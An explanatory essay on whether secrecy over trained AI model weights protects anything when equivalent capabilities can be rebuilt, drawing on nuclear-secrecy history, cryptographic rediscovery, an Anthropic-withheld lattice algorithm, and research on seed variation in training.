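# Withholding Trained Model Weights When Their Capability Can Be Reproduced

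## Weights, recipes and capabilities: what can be kept secret

Companies that build advanced AI models decide whether to release each model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a company withholds the weights, outsiders can use the model only through the company's own service, if at all. Governments care about this decision because some models can now help with attacks on computer systems, and nobody can recall the weights once strangers have copied them. But other developers can train their own models to do the same work about as well, and some of them publish the weights. The original weights may then stay secret, but outsiders can get a similar ability from another model. The debate over withholding is about how much this secrecy protects, against whom, and for how long.

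### What a weight file is

The models in question are neural networks, most of them language models. A language model is a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with a very large set of other numbers called weights, and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model does when somebody runs it. The layout of the operations is the model's architecture. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

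Training sets the weights. The developer starts them at random values, feeds the model a stretch of text, and measures how badly it predicted each next token. That error is a single number, the loss L. Calculus gives, for every weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves the weight a little that way:

w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size that the developer chooses. The program repeats the step a very large number of times, using a new batch of text each time. Later stages of training use a similar update, but they reward good answers instead of good predictions.

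*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) follows a common division of the inputs to this process into compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, and training compute is the total arithmetic that produces a set of weights, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, gave figures for models that came out in 2023. It estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took the equivalent of thousands of years of work by a single graphics processor, and cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes.

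The trained weights are small by comparison. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company released in July 2026, gives 2.8 trillion weights. Only 104 billion of them work on any one token, because the network sends each token through 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* gives 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and an estimate of about 1.5 trillion for xAI's Grok 4.5. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, found that the K3 weights took up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the website where developers post models. That is about four and a half bits per weight, since Moonshot stores them in a compressed format. K3's successor has the same number of weights, and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts its file at about 5.6 terabytes at the more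 usual sixteen bits per weight.

Either version fits on one or two consumer hard drives. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying such a file is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access to it (AGI is a hypothetical AI that could do all the mental work people do). Running the model is much harder, and ITHome notes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running one this size.

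### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests through a website or a programming interface. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a closed model to a helper whose company controls your dealings with it, and an open model to a helper that goes home with you and does whatever you want. The same article reports that Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer cannot ban someone who has their own copy of the model.

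"Open" here means that the file is available, whatever the licence terms. Willison points out that Moonshot avoids the phrase "open source" for K3, and that its licence requires larger businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Such terms restrain companies that worry about lawsuits, but they do little to restrain anyone else and don't get the file back. RAND considers securing particular copies of a model to have no value once its developer has made it public.

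### Four things a state or company can withhold

People often compare withholding model weights to nuclear secrecy. The comparison is confusing unless it distinguishes the kinds of things a government or company might hide, because an outsider must do different work to overcome each kind of secrecy.

One kind of secret is a fact or an idea, such as the critical mass of uranium-235, the least amount that will sustain a chain reaction. Physicists in another country can calculate and measure it, and they will get the same answer if they do the work properly.

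The design of an implosion bomb specifies how to arrange explosives so that they squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly. With a good deal of calculation and testing, another team can come up with a design that works, though probably a different one.

Someone can know everything about a physical material, such as enriched uranium, without having any of it. Making a kilogram takes an industrial plant, and if a thief steals that kilogram, the owner no longer has it.

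Trained artifacts, such as the weight file of a closed model like Claude, are the unusual case. Like enriched uranium, the weights come from a long and expensive industrial process, but a thief can copy them like a document and leave the original in place. Nobody could work out the exact numbers by reasoning, as they could with a critical mass, but nobody needs to, because different weights with the same capabilities would serve just as well.

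An AI company holds ideas, designs and artifacts, which are kept in different places. At Los Alamos, as AI Frontiers recounts, staff could not discuss their work at the dinner table, because much of what the project had to hide was in people's heads. AI companies have secrets of this kind too. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the field's most valuable techniques are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The 2.8 trillion numbers that make up a model's weights could not leak in conversation.

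### Recipe, insight, capability

A recipe is everything needed to train a model apart from compute: the architecture, the data, the code, the settings, and the practical skill to use them. An algorithmic insight is a single technique or piece of design know-how that makes models better, or cheaper to train or run. A recipe normally contains many insights, along with many routine details that also have to be right.

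Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to illustrate the difference between stealing an insight and stealing a model. Someone who had obtained the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. To do so, they would have needed compute, data and engineers. A thief can use stolen weights as soon as they are loaded onto suitable machines.

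A capability is something a model can do, such as find a flaw in a browser or answer graduate-level chemistry questions. An equivalent model is a different set of weights that performs the tasks in question about as well, so a model can be equivalent for some tasks and not others. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, is an example. Moonshot released its weights on 5 November 2026, and ITHome printed its scores beside those of closed models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 38.1, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for Astra. An equivalent of Opus 5.5 was therefore free to download for the first kind of work but not for the second, which is why a claim that an open model "has caught up" should name the task.

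### Protected against whom

The protected period of a withheld model is the time between its creation and the day a stated kind of outsider has an equivalent one. The phrase means very little without stating the kind of outsider. In their framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what it would take to secure a given insight against an adversary of a given level of capability. Specifying the adversary in this way also works for weights.

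*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, describes a test in which models tried to carry out a simulated cyberattack from start to finish. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, while Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten. On average, Kimi K3 got as far as step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the results reflect what those models can do rather than what a customer would get from them.

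Suppose a company withholds one of those strongest models. The protected period for this capability is zero against a rival laboratory that already has a model in the six-or-seven range, because that rival doesn't need the withheld weights for it. The rival may still badly want the weights for other reasons.

Whether the capability was protected from anyone who can download a file depends on the success rate one requires. K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, so if the requirement is success on most attempts, the capability was still protected when K3's weights came out on 27 July 2026. But an attacker who can try again may not need reliability. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, which is roughly what the best closed models achieved in a single try. Whether K3 counts as equivalent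 to those models then depends on whether the target notices the failed attempts. One success in ten runs is thin evidence, though, and the true rate could be under 1 per cent or over 40.

The bar also moves quickly. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, *Sovereign by necessity?* reports a score of 32 per cent for K3. ITHome reports 74.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro about three months later, and 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The K3 and K3.1 Pro results may come from different set-ups, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a difference in set-up is very unlikely to explain all of it.

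The protected period could last many years against a small group that has to train its own model. Such a group cannot raise the tens of millions of dollars that GPT-4 reportedly cost, let alone enough for a current frontier model. But once someone else publishes an equivalent model, the group can download it, or rent access to it without owning the hardware. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison counted seven providers renting out the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

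### Four routes to the same capability

An outsider who wants a withheld capability can get it in four ways.

Outsiders can obtain the weights file by hacking, bribing an insider, or receiving a leak. By RAND's count in 2024, this had happened at least once, and arguably twice, to a model among the most capable of its time. The new holder then needs only machines to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

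Others can use a published, stolen or rediscovered recipe to train a different set of weights with the same abilities. RAND accepts that this can be done without theft, but stresses that it requires all the original ingredients, including compute, data and algorithmic improvements.

Outsiders can use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of the withheld one. This works against a model that a company sells as a service, but it is much harder against one that outsiders can never query. Banning suspicious customers does not fully prevent distillation, since, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

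Another option for people without the weights is to wait for somebody else to release an open-weight equivalent. This costs nothing, and the release also helps people who take other routes. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot published a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure along with the weights, which gives part of a recipe to people who would rather train their own model.

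An outsider will take whichever route is quickest for them. If T stands for the time each would take, counted from the creation of the withheld model, then the protected period P against that outsider is

P = min(T(file), T(retraining), T(distillation), T(open release))

Suppose, as an invented example, that a thief could steal a poorly guarded weights file in one month, a rival could retrain the model in eighteen months or distill it in twelve, and an open release will arrive in nine. Poor security gives a protected period of one month. Security that holds for five years gives nine months, the same as perfect security. Guarding the file therefore adds at most eight months. If the open release came after five weeks instead, the same security would add about one week.

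The developer has strong control over the first of these times and some control over the next two, because it can guard its recipe and choose who queries the model. It has almost no control over the last, which depends on what Moonshot, DeepSeek or another company decides to publish. Whether a weight file is worth keeping secret therefore depends on how long the quickest remaining route would take the particular outsider of concern, and whether that delay justifies the downsides of secrecy.

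## What secrecy protects when the secret is an idea or a design

The quickest way to get a secret idea or design is often to rediscover it, which requires neither theft nor access to anything the owner holds.

### Why other people reach the same answer

In a lump of uranium-235, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which may split other nuclei or escape through the surface. The lump produces neutrons in proportion to its volume but loses them roughly in proportion to its surface area. Volume grows faster than surface area, so a large enough lump keeps enough neutrons to sustain the reaction. The mass required depends on properties of uranium that any well-equipped laboratory can measure. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated it at about a pound. Their estimate was far too low because they had to guess one of those properties, but anyone who later measured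 it properly could correct the mistake.

The same is true of mathematical ideas. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT independently developed essentially the same method, which became RSA and still protects much of the internet's traffic. GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's discovery only in 1997, twenty years after its secrecy had stopped protecting the method.

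Rediscovery may get faster when researchers use the same tool. According to The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6*, a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of professors in California independently solved the same open problem with the same OpenAI model and submitted their papers three hours apart. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum effects to stop anyone from copying an encrypted message. The teams took different approaches, but both knew that the problem was open and worth attacking. The case is therefore little evidence of how long a secret would last if it answered a question that nobody else was asking.

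### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the American government, began an experiment to find out how hard it would be for newcomers to design one. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country would next acquire the bomb. The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden, who had a similar background, took over when Pipkorn left.

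They had to design an explosive with a militarily significant yield, using only information from the open literature. They had some computing and technical support but no access to classified documents. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and experienced weapons designers sent back the result they thought it would have produced.

The physicists decided that designing a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would be too easy to prove much, so they chose the harder implosion design. By the time the experiment ended in April 1967, they had spent about three person-years on it over two and a half calendar years. The laboratory's weapons experts judged the design credible. According to a 2003 account in The Guardian, a colleague eventually told Dobson and Selden that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the one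 dropped on Hiroshima.

This is good evidence that secrecy could not have kept the basic design of an atomic bomb from a competent state for long. It is a single trial, though, and the participants had advantages. They knew from the start that an implosion bomb worked, and the simulated experiments gave them reliable data without the years a real programme would spend building equipment and getting tests wrong. But a real programme would have had more than two people.

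In 1976, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Phillips thought a design by a below-average physics student would show the government that it needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, but the government classified his work.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret". Most other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but this information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen working alone from published sources. Lawmakers had good reason to write the rule this way if they wanted secrecy to last, because ordinary classification doesn't restrict people who work out the same idea without seeing the classified document.

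The government tested the doctrine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot, wanted to show that the central idea behind the hydrogen bomb was not much of a secret. He read unclassified material, toured weapons plants, interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, and worked out that radiation from an exploding fission bomb compresses a separate store of fusion fuel. He described this in an article for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, and the government sued to stop publication.

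As Zhang and Henderson recount, the government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger came from putting certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Robert Warren somewhat reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized nation develop one faster by avoiding approaches that don't work.

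While the case was in court, a researcher found a classified report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, set out much of the same material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue. No appeal court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

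The injunction had held for a little under six months. The idea itself had stayed secret from the American public for twenty-eight years, since Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with it in 1951. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb of this kind in 1955, and Britain, China and France had all followed by 1968. Secrecy therefore lasted between four and seventeen years against rival states with their own weapons laboratories, and longest against magazine readers, who could do the least with the information.

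Zhang and Henderson think the same law could apply to AI. If people could retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be born secret. For a closed model with a working filter, the rule might cover only the outputs. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct it.

### The existence proof

Unlike the builders of the first bombs, Morland and the Livermore physicists knew from the start that the bomb worked. This kind of knowledge, called an existence proof, helps others do something even when the method is hidden, because they know it can be done.

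The clearest example comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. Werner Heisenberg at first didn't believe the news of Hiroshima, and gave a rough argument that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Eight days later he gave his colleagues a lecture that got the physics approximately right. He had picked up a few details from the newspapers, but the main change was that he now knew his earlier answer had to be wrong.

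News that somebody has succeeded gets other teams to start and keep going, and any clues that come with it shorten their search. Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches, each takes a team six months to try, and at most one works. A team that sees only a one-in-five chance that any of them works may never start, or may give up after three failures. The news removes that doubt. If the team has no idea which approach is right, it will still need 33 months on average, as long as if it had started without the news and not quit. If the announcement also makes clear that the answer is one of two approaches, the average drops to nine months.

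In March 2026 Google tried to prove a result without revealing how it had reached it. It had estimated what a quantum computer would need to break a type of digital signature that many cryptocurrencies use. sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that it withheld the quantum circuits behind the estimate and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a claim is true without learning why. Within days Tiepelt (2026), on the forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, pointed to a paper from the previous year that had reached resource figures of similar size for RSA and had shown its methods. He found Google's numbers unsurprising and thought that Google had probably used similar optimisations. This was a guess, and he didn't produce the circuits, but anyone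 who wanted to produce them would now have known where to start.

### How long technical secrets last

In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. It thought it more reasonable to assume that others would learn it in as little as one year, through independent discovery, espionage or other means. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired the task force, and Teller was a member, so the group was hardly hostile to military secrecy. But it also thought that secrecy slowed American research by keeping information from people who could use or criticise it, and it suggested that the government could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent.

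The estimate was a judgement by experienced people, not a measurement, but several cases fit it. Researchers at MIT rediscovered Cocks's method after four years, and the Soviet test came about four years after the hydrogen bomb idea. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, stayed secret much longer. Designers at IBM knew of it in 1974 but kept quiet at the request of the National Security Agency, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir did not publish it until 1990. Very few people outside government worked on such attacks in the 1970s, which probably explains most of the difference.

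If the number and ability of the people looking matter this much, strong AI models should change how quickly secrets are rediscovered. NIST, the American standards agency, spent two years and two rounds of expert review on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic has not released to the general public, then improved the best-known attack in 60 hours and effectively cut the scheme's key strength in half. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, human cryptographers might have taken years to find it, but another company with an equally good model might have found it within days if it had also thought to examine HAWK.

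### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, is harder to rediscover than a fact or a diagram. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is an example. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If that's right, a stolen blueprint reveals much less than it seems to, and a country that stops designing weapons can lose the ability even if it keeps all its files.

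"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on interviews with American weapons designers, who explained that their computer programs only approximated what happens inside a bomb. Designers had to judge how far to trust a calculation, particularly when a new design departed from those the laboratory had tested. They learned this over years of working with older colleagues and comparing predictions with the results of explosions. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so the people with this experience would eventually retire without passing it on. A later generation would then have to reinvent part of the craft, which is the "uninvention" in the title.

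The spread of the atomic bomb provides some evidence that tacit knowledge matters. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test one until 1949. Britain had scientists at Los Alamos during the war and still needed more than five years from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test. These delays are poor measures of tacit knowledge, however, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, the main obstacle to a bomb.

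The Nth Country Experiment only partly tests whether building a nuclear weapon requires tacit knowledge. Dobson and Selden, who had served no apprenticeship in weapons design, produced a credible design in about three person-years. But they did not build a bomb, so nobody had to machine plutonium, cast explosives to the right tolerance or find out why a test had failed, and these tasks require much of the practical skill. The designers who answered their questions had also learned from real tests, so their tacit knowledge entered the experiment through the answers. And the laboratory could judge the design credible only because its own experts knew what a working bomb looked like.

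So the experiment is strong evidence against relying on secrecy to protect a first, crude design, but only weak evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, who were writing about whether people could build weapons and trust them. Tacit knowledge protects whatever takes practice to do, even if nobody tries to keep it secret, and it spreads mainly when the people who have it move. Training an AI model also takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, but using a finished algorithm takes almost none, because other people can follow the steps as soon as they have them.

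### An algorithm that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had an algorithm of this kind in November 2026. Many secure connections begin with a mathematical problem that is easy to set and hard to solve. For RSA the problem is factoring large numbers, which a big enough quantum computer could do. No such computer exists yet, but NIST has already adopted replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. They use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the schemes efficient but might help an attacker.

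Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these lattice problems faster than any earlier method once the grids are large enough. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential, but the advantage appears only at sizes far larger than those people use. As an invented example, suppose an exponential method takes 2^(n/4) steps and a quasi-polynomial one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the exponential method takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the quasi-polynomial one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At n = 16,384, the quasi-polynomial method is faster, with 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but nobody could run either of them.

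The real algorithm has the same problem. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the lowest security levels of the two standards. Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic. In *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity* (Ilanko, 2026), Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland, compares the algorithm to a recipe that needs more eggs than all the chickens in the world could lay.

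Anthropic shared the results with a group of outside experts on 16 November, according to Galbraith, and published them on the 30th. Some of those experts belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new 21-member panel including researchers from MIT and Stanford. The panel found that the result gave conventional computers no new way to break lattice-based cryptography, and it advised organisations to keep replacing RSA and similar systems. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the panel's reasoning that delay would leave people relying on systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

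The contents stayed secret for those two weeks, but word got out that there was something to hide. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, said he was "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had major cryptographic results, according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*. The same article repeated claims about a fast method for factoring, which would have broken RSA on ordinary computers. Those claims were false, as were claims on social media that somebody had already broken RSA. On Friday 27 November Aaronson wrote that the coming breakthrough would not endanger any system in use. Two days later, an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the review panel's new website and set off more speculation, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack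 quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The site mentioned a "forthcoming statement" but gave no details, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

A workshop title and a list of names were enough for one outsider to work out which branch of cryptography was involved. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, noticed that MIT had hosted a workshop called Lattice Frontier in mid-November, just as the panel appeared. CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* reports that he thought Claude might have found an advance against lattices that fell short of a practical attack, and he was right.

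No one is known to have rederived the algorithm before publication. Two weeks is very little time to reproduce a result whose paper runs to 283 pages, and the most prominent rumours wrongly pointed to factoring. Anthropic has not said when its models found the algorithm, so it may have been secret for much longer than two weeks. Because Anthropic ended the secrecy by publishing, the episode doesn't show how long the algorithm would otherwise have stayed secret.

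Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thought the secrecy had lasted too long. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, he argued that Anthropic had little reason to hide a result with no immediate implications for online security. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public. Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken* reported that Ciaran Martin, formerly Britain's cyber security chief, called the handling a circus in a CNN interview. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, instead blamed the commentators who could not wait and thought the new panel had worked as intended.

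Knodel is right that the review was worth having. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, published a claim that a quantum computer could solve a central lattice problem efficiently. The claim alarmed the field until others found a mistake eight days later, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. So publishing at once can also cause a scare. But Anthropic's critics have the stronger argument about reassuring the public. Aaronson had already told the public that deployed systems were safe, and Anthropic could have said the same that day without revealing any of the mathematics.

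A company has a reason not to promise such reassurance every time. If it always announced quickly that a finding was harmless, outsiders would infer from its silence that it had found something dangerous, and therefore that such a thing could be found. But this reason matters most when the company can keep outsiders from noticing its silence, and by the last week of November Anthropic's was widely discussed.

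Anyone can now try to improve the algorithm. The review panel expects researchers to make it more efficient, but considers it an open question whether they could ever make it efficient enough to break the standards. Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but as of 1 December no outside mathematicians had checked them, and only AI models had compared the Lean statements with the papers. Anthropic has published this one result but still holds the weights of the models that found it, which could be used to look for others. Galbraith noted that Anthropic had not reported how long the project took or what the computing cost, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much work another company's model would need to find the next result.

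## Why a particular set of weights cannot be worked out by reasoning

The weights of a language model depend on the path that one training run happened to take, whereas the critical mass of uranium-235 is a fact about uranium. Two teams that calculate the critical mass from good measurements will get nearly the same number, and the average of their results will probably be closer to the truth. If the teams each train a language model from the same recipe, the models may score about equally well, but their files will have almost no numbers in common, and a model made by averaging the files will usually be much worse than either.

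### Where the arbitrary numbers come from

A network consists of layers of neurons, units that each combine their inputs using their own weights and pass on a result. If two neurons in a layer started with identical weights, every training update would change them identically, and the two could never do more than one neuron. Developers therefore use a random-number generator to set the starting weights. The generator begins from a number called the seed, and a different seed gives different starting weights.

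The order of the training data also affects the final weights, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 0, and each example moves it halfway towards that example's target value, which is 0 for example A and 1 for example B. If A comes first, the weight stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. If B comes first, it moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25.

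Computers also round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real processors keep many more digits, but training involves an enormous number of sums. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics processor may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine them in a pattern particular to that hardware, so different machines round differently. Results can also vary between runs on the same machine, for instance because some software chooses among several routines by timing them and may choose a different one next time.

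Training tends to amplify these differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed, but changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training pictures, the two models' accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points, though they finished at 90.0 and 90.12 per cent. In batches of 100 runs, models that differed only in their starting values disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the test pictures. Models that differed only because of variation in low-level calculations, such as rounding, disagreed on almost as many, 10.5 per cent.

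### Many files for one function

Even if two runs learned exactly the same function, their files could look completely different. Take a layer with two neurons:

f(x) = v₁·σ(w₁x) + v₂·σ(w₂x)

Here σ is a fixed function that each neuron applies to its input. Swapping w₁ with w₂ and v₁ with v₂ changes the file but not f(x). A layer of 1,000 neurons can be ordered in 1,000! ways, which is about 10²⁵⁶⁷, and a large model has many layers that can each be reordered independently. With some common choices of σ, we can also double w₁ and halve v₁ without changing the output, so the number of equivalent files is limited only by the precision of the numbers.

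The training data gives no reason to prefer one of these orderings over another, so nobody could work out the actual file by reasoning from the data, even if they somehow worked out the right function.

But two separate runs generally don't learn the same function. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all the random noise from training, made two copies of a network, and altered one of them slightly. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies diverge. To see how far apart they had ended up, the researchers measured the loss at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights:

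θ(α) = α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

The loss rose in the middle, which means the networks had settled in different low-loss regions. The researchers then reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as they could, and the rise remained. A better matching method might have removed it, but they thought this unlikely and concluded that the networks computed different things.

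The same small change had much less effect when they made it 0.5 per cent of the way through training. But continuing randomness, which ordinary training has, still matters after that point. When Summers and Dinneen trained identically for 50 of 500 passes and allowed randomness from then on, the final accuracy varied nearly as much as if they had allowed it throughout.

### What happens when researchers change only the seed

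If every training run produced a model with different abilities, a particular set of weights would be very valuable, because nobody could count on getting another as good. Researchers have tested whether abilities differ between runs by repeating the entire training process.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies scored 75.9 per cent on ordinary test pictures, with a spread of about 0.11 points. Their scores varied much more on pictures that differed from the training set.

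Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on the developer's test. They illustrate this with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast people infect each other and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early data can be used to estimate only this difference, so β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Yet under the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5 per cent in the second. Language models have vastly more parameters, so text can determine their predictions on ordinary sentences fairly well without determining their behaviour on unusual ones.

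In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, 25 times. Every run used the same architecture, collection of text and number of steps, but different starting weights and a different order of examples. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. Chance may explain some of these differences, but the team, who also worked at Google, no longer had the exact original dataset and had to change some settings. They distinguish the artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. They repeated the procedure reasonably well but did not recover the artifact.

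Later experiments used larger models. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues at Meta trained ten models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, which has about seven billion weights. The models were trained on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the final models averaged 70.08 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.89 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, or about three problems. On most tests, the variation from different starting weights was smaller than the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions.

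Newer evidence is similar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of one language-model set-up. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights, and found only two outliers, both with sudden jumps in loss during training.

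Models with similar scores can still give quite different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Models that differed only in seed ended at about 0.5. If four answers to a question are equally common, a κ of 0.5 means the models agree on roughly five questions in eight. An equivalent model may therefore succeed at the same rate as a withheld one but on different problems. Someone who wants to know exactly which questions the withheld model gets wrong needs that model, or at least access to it.

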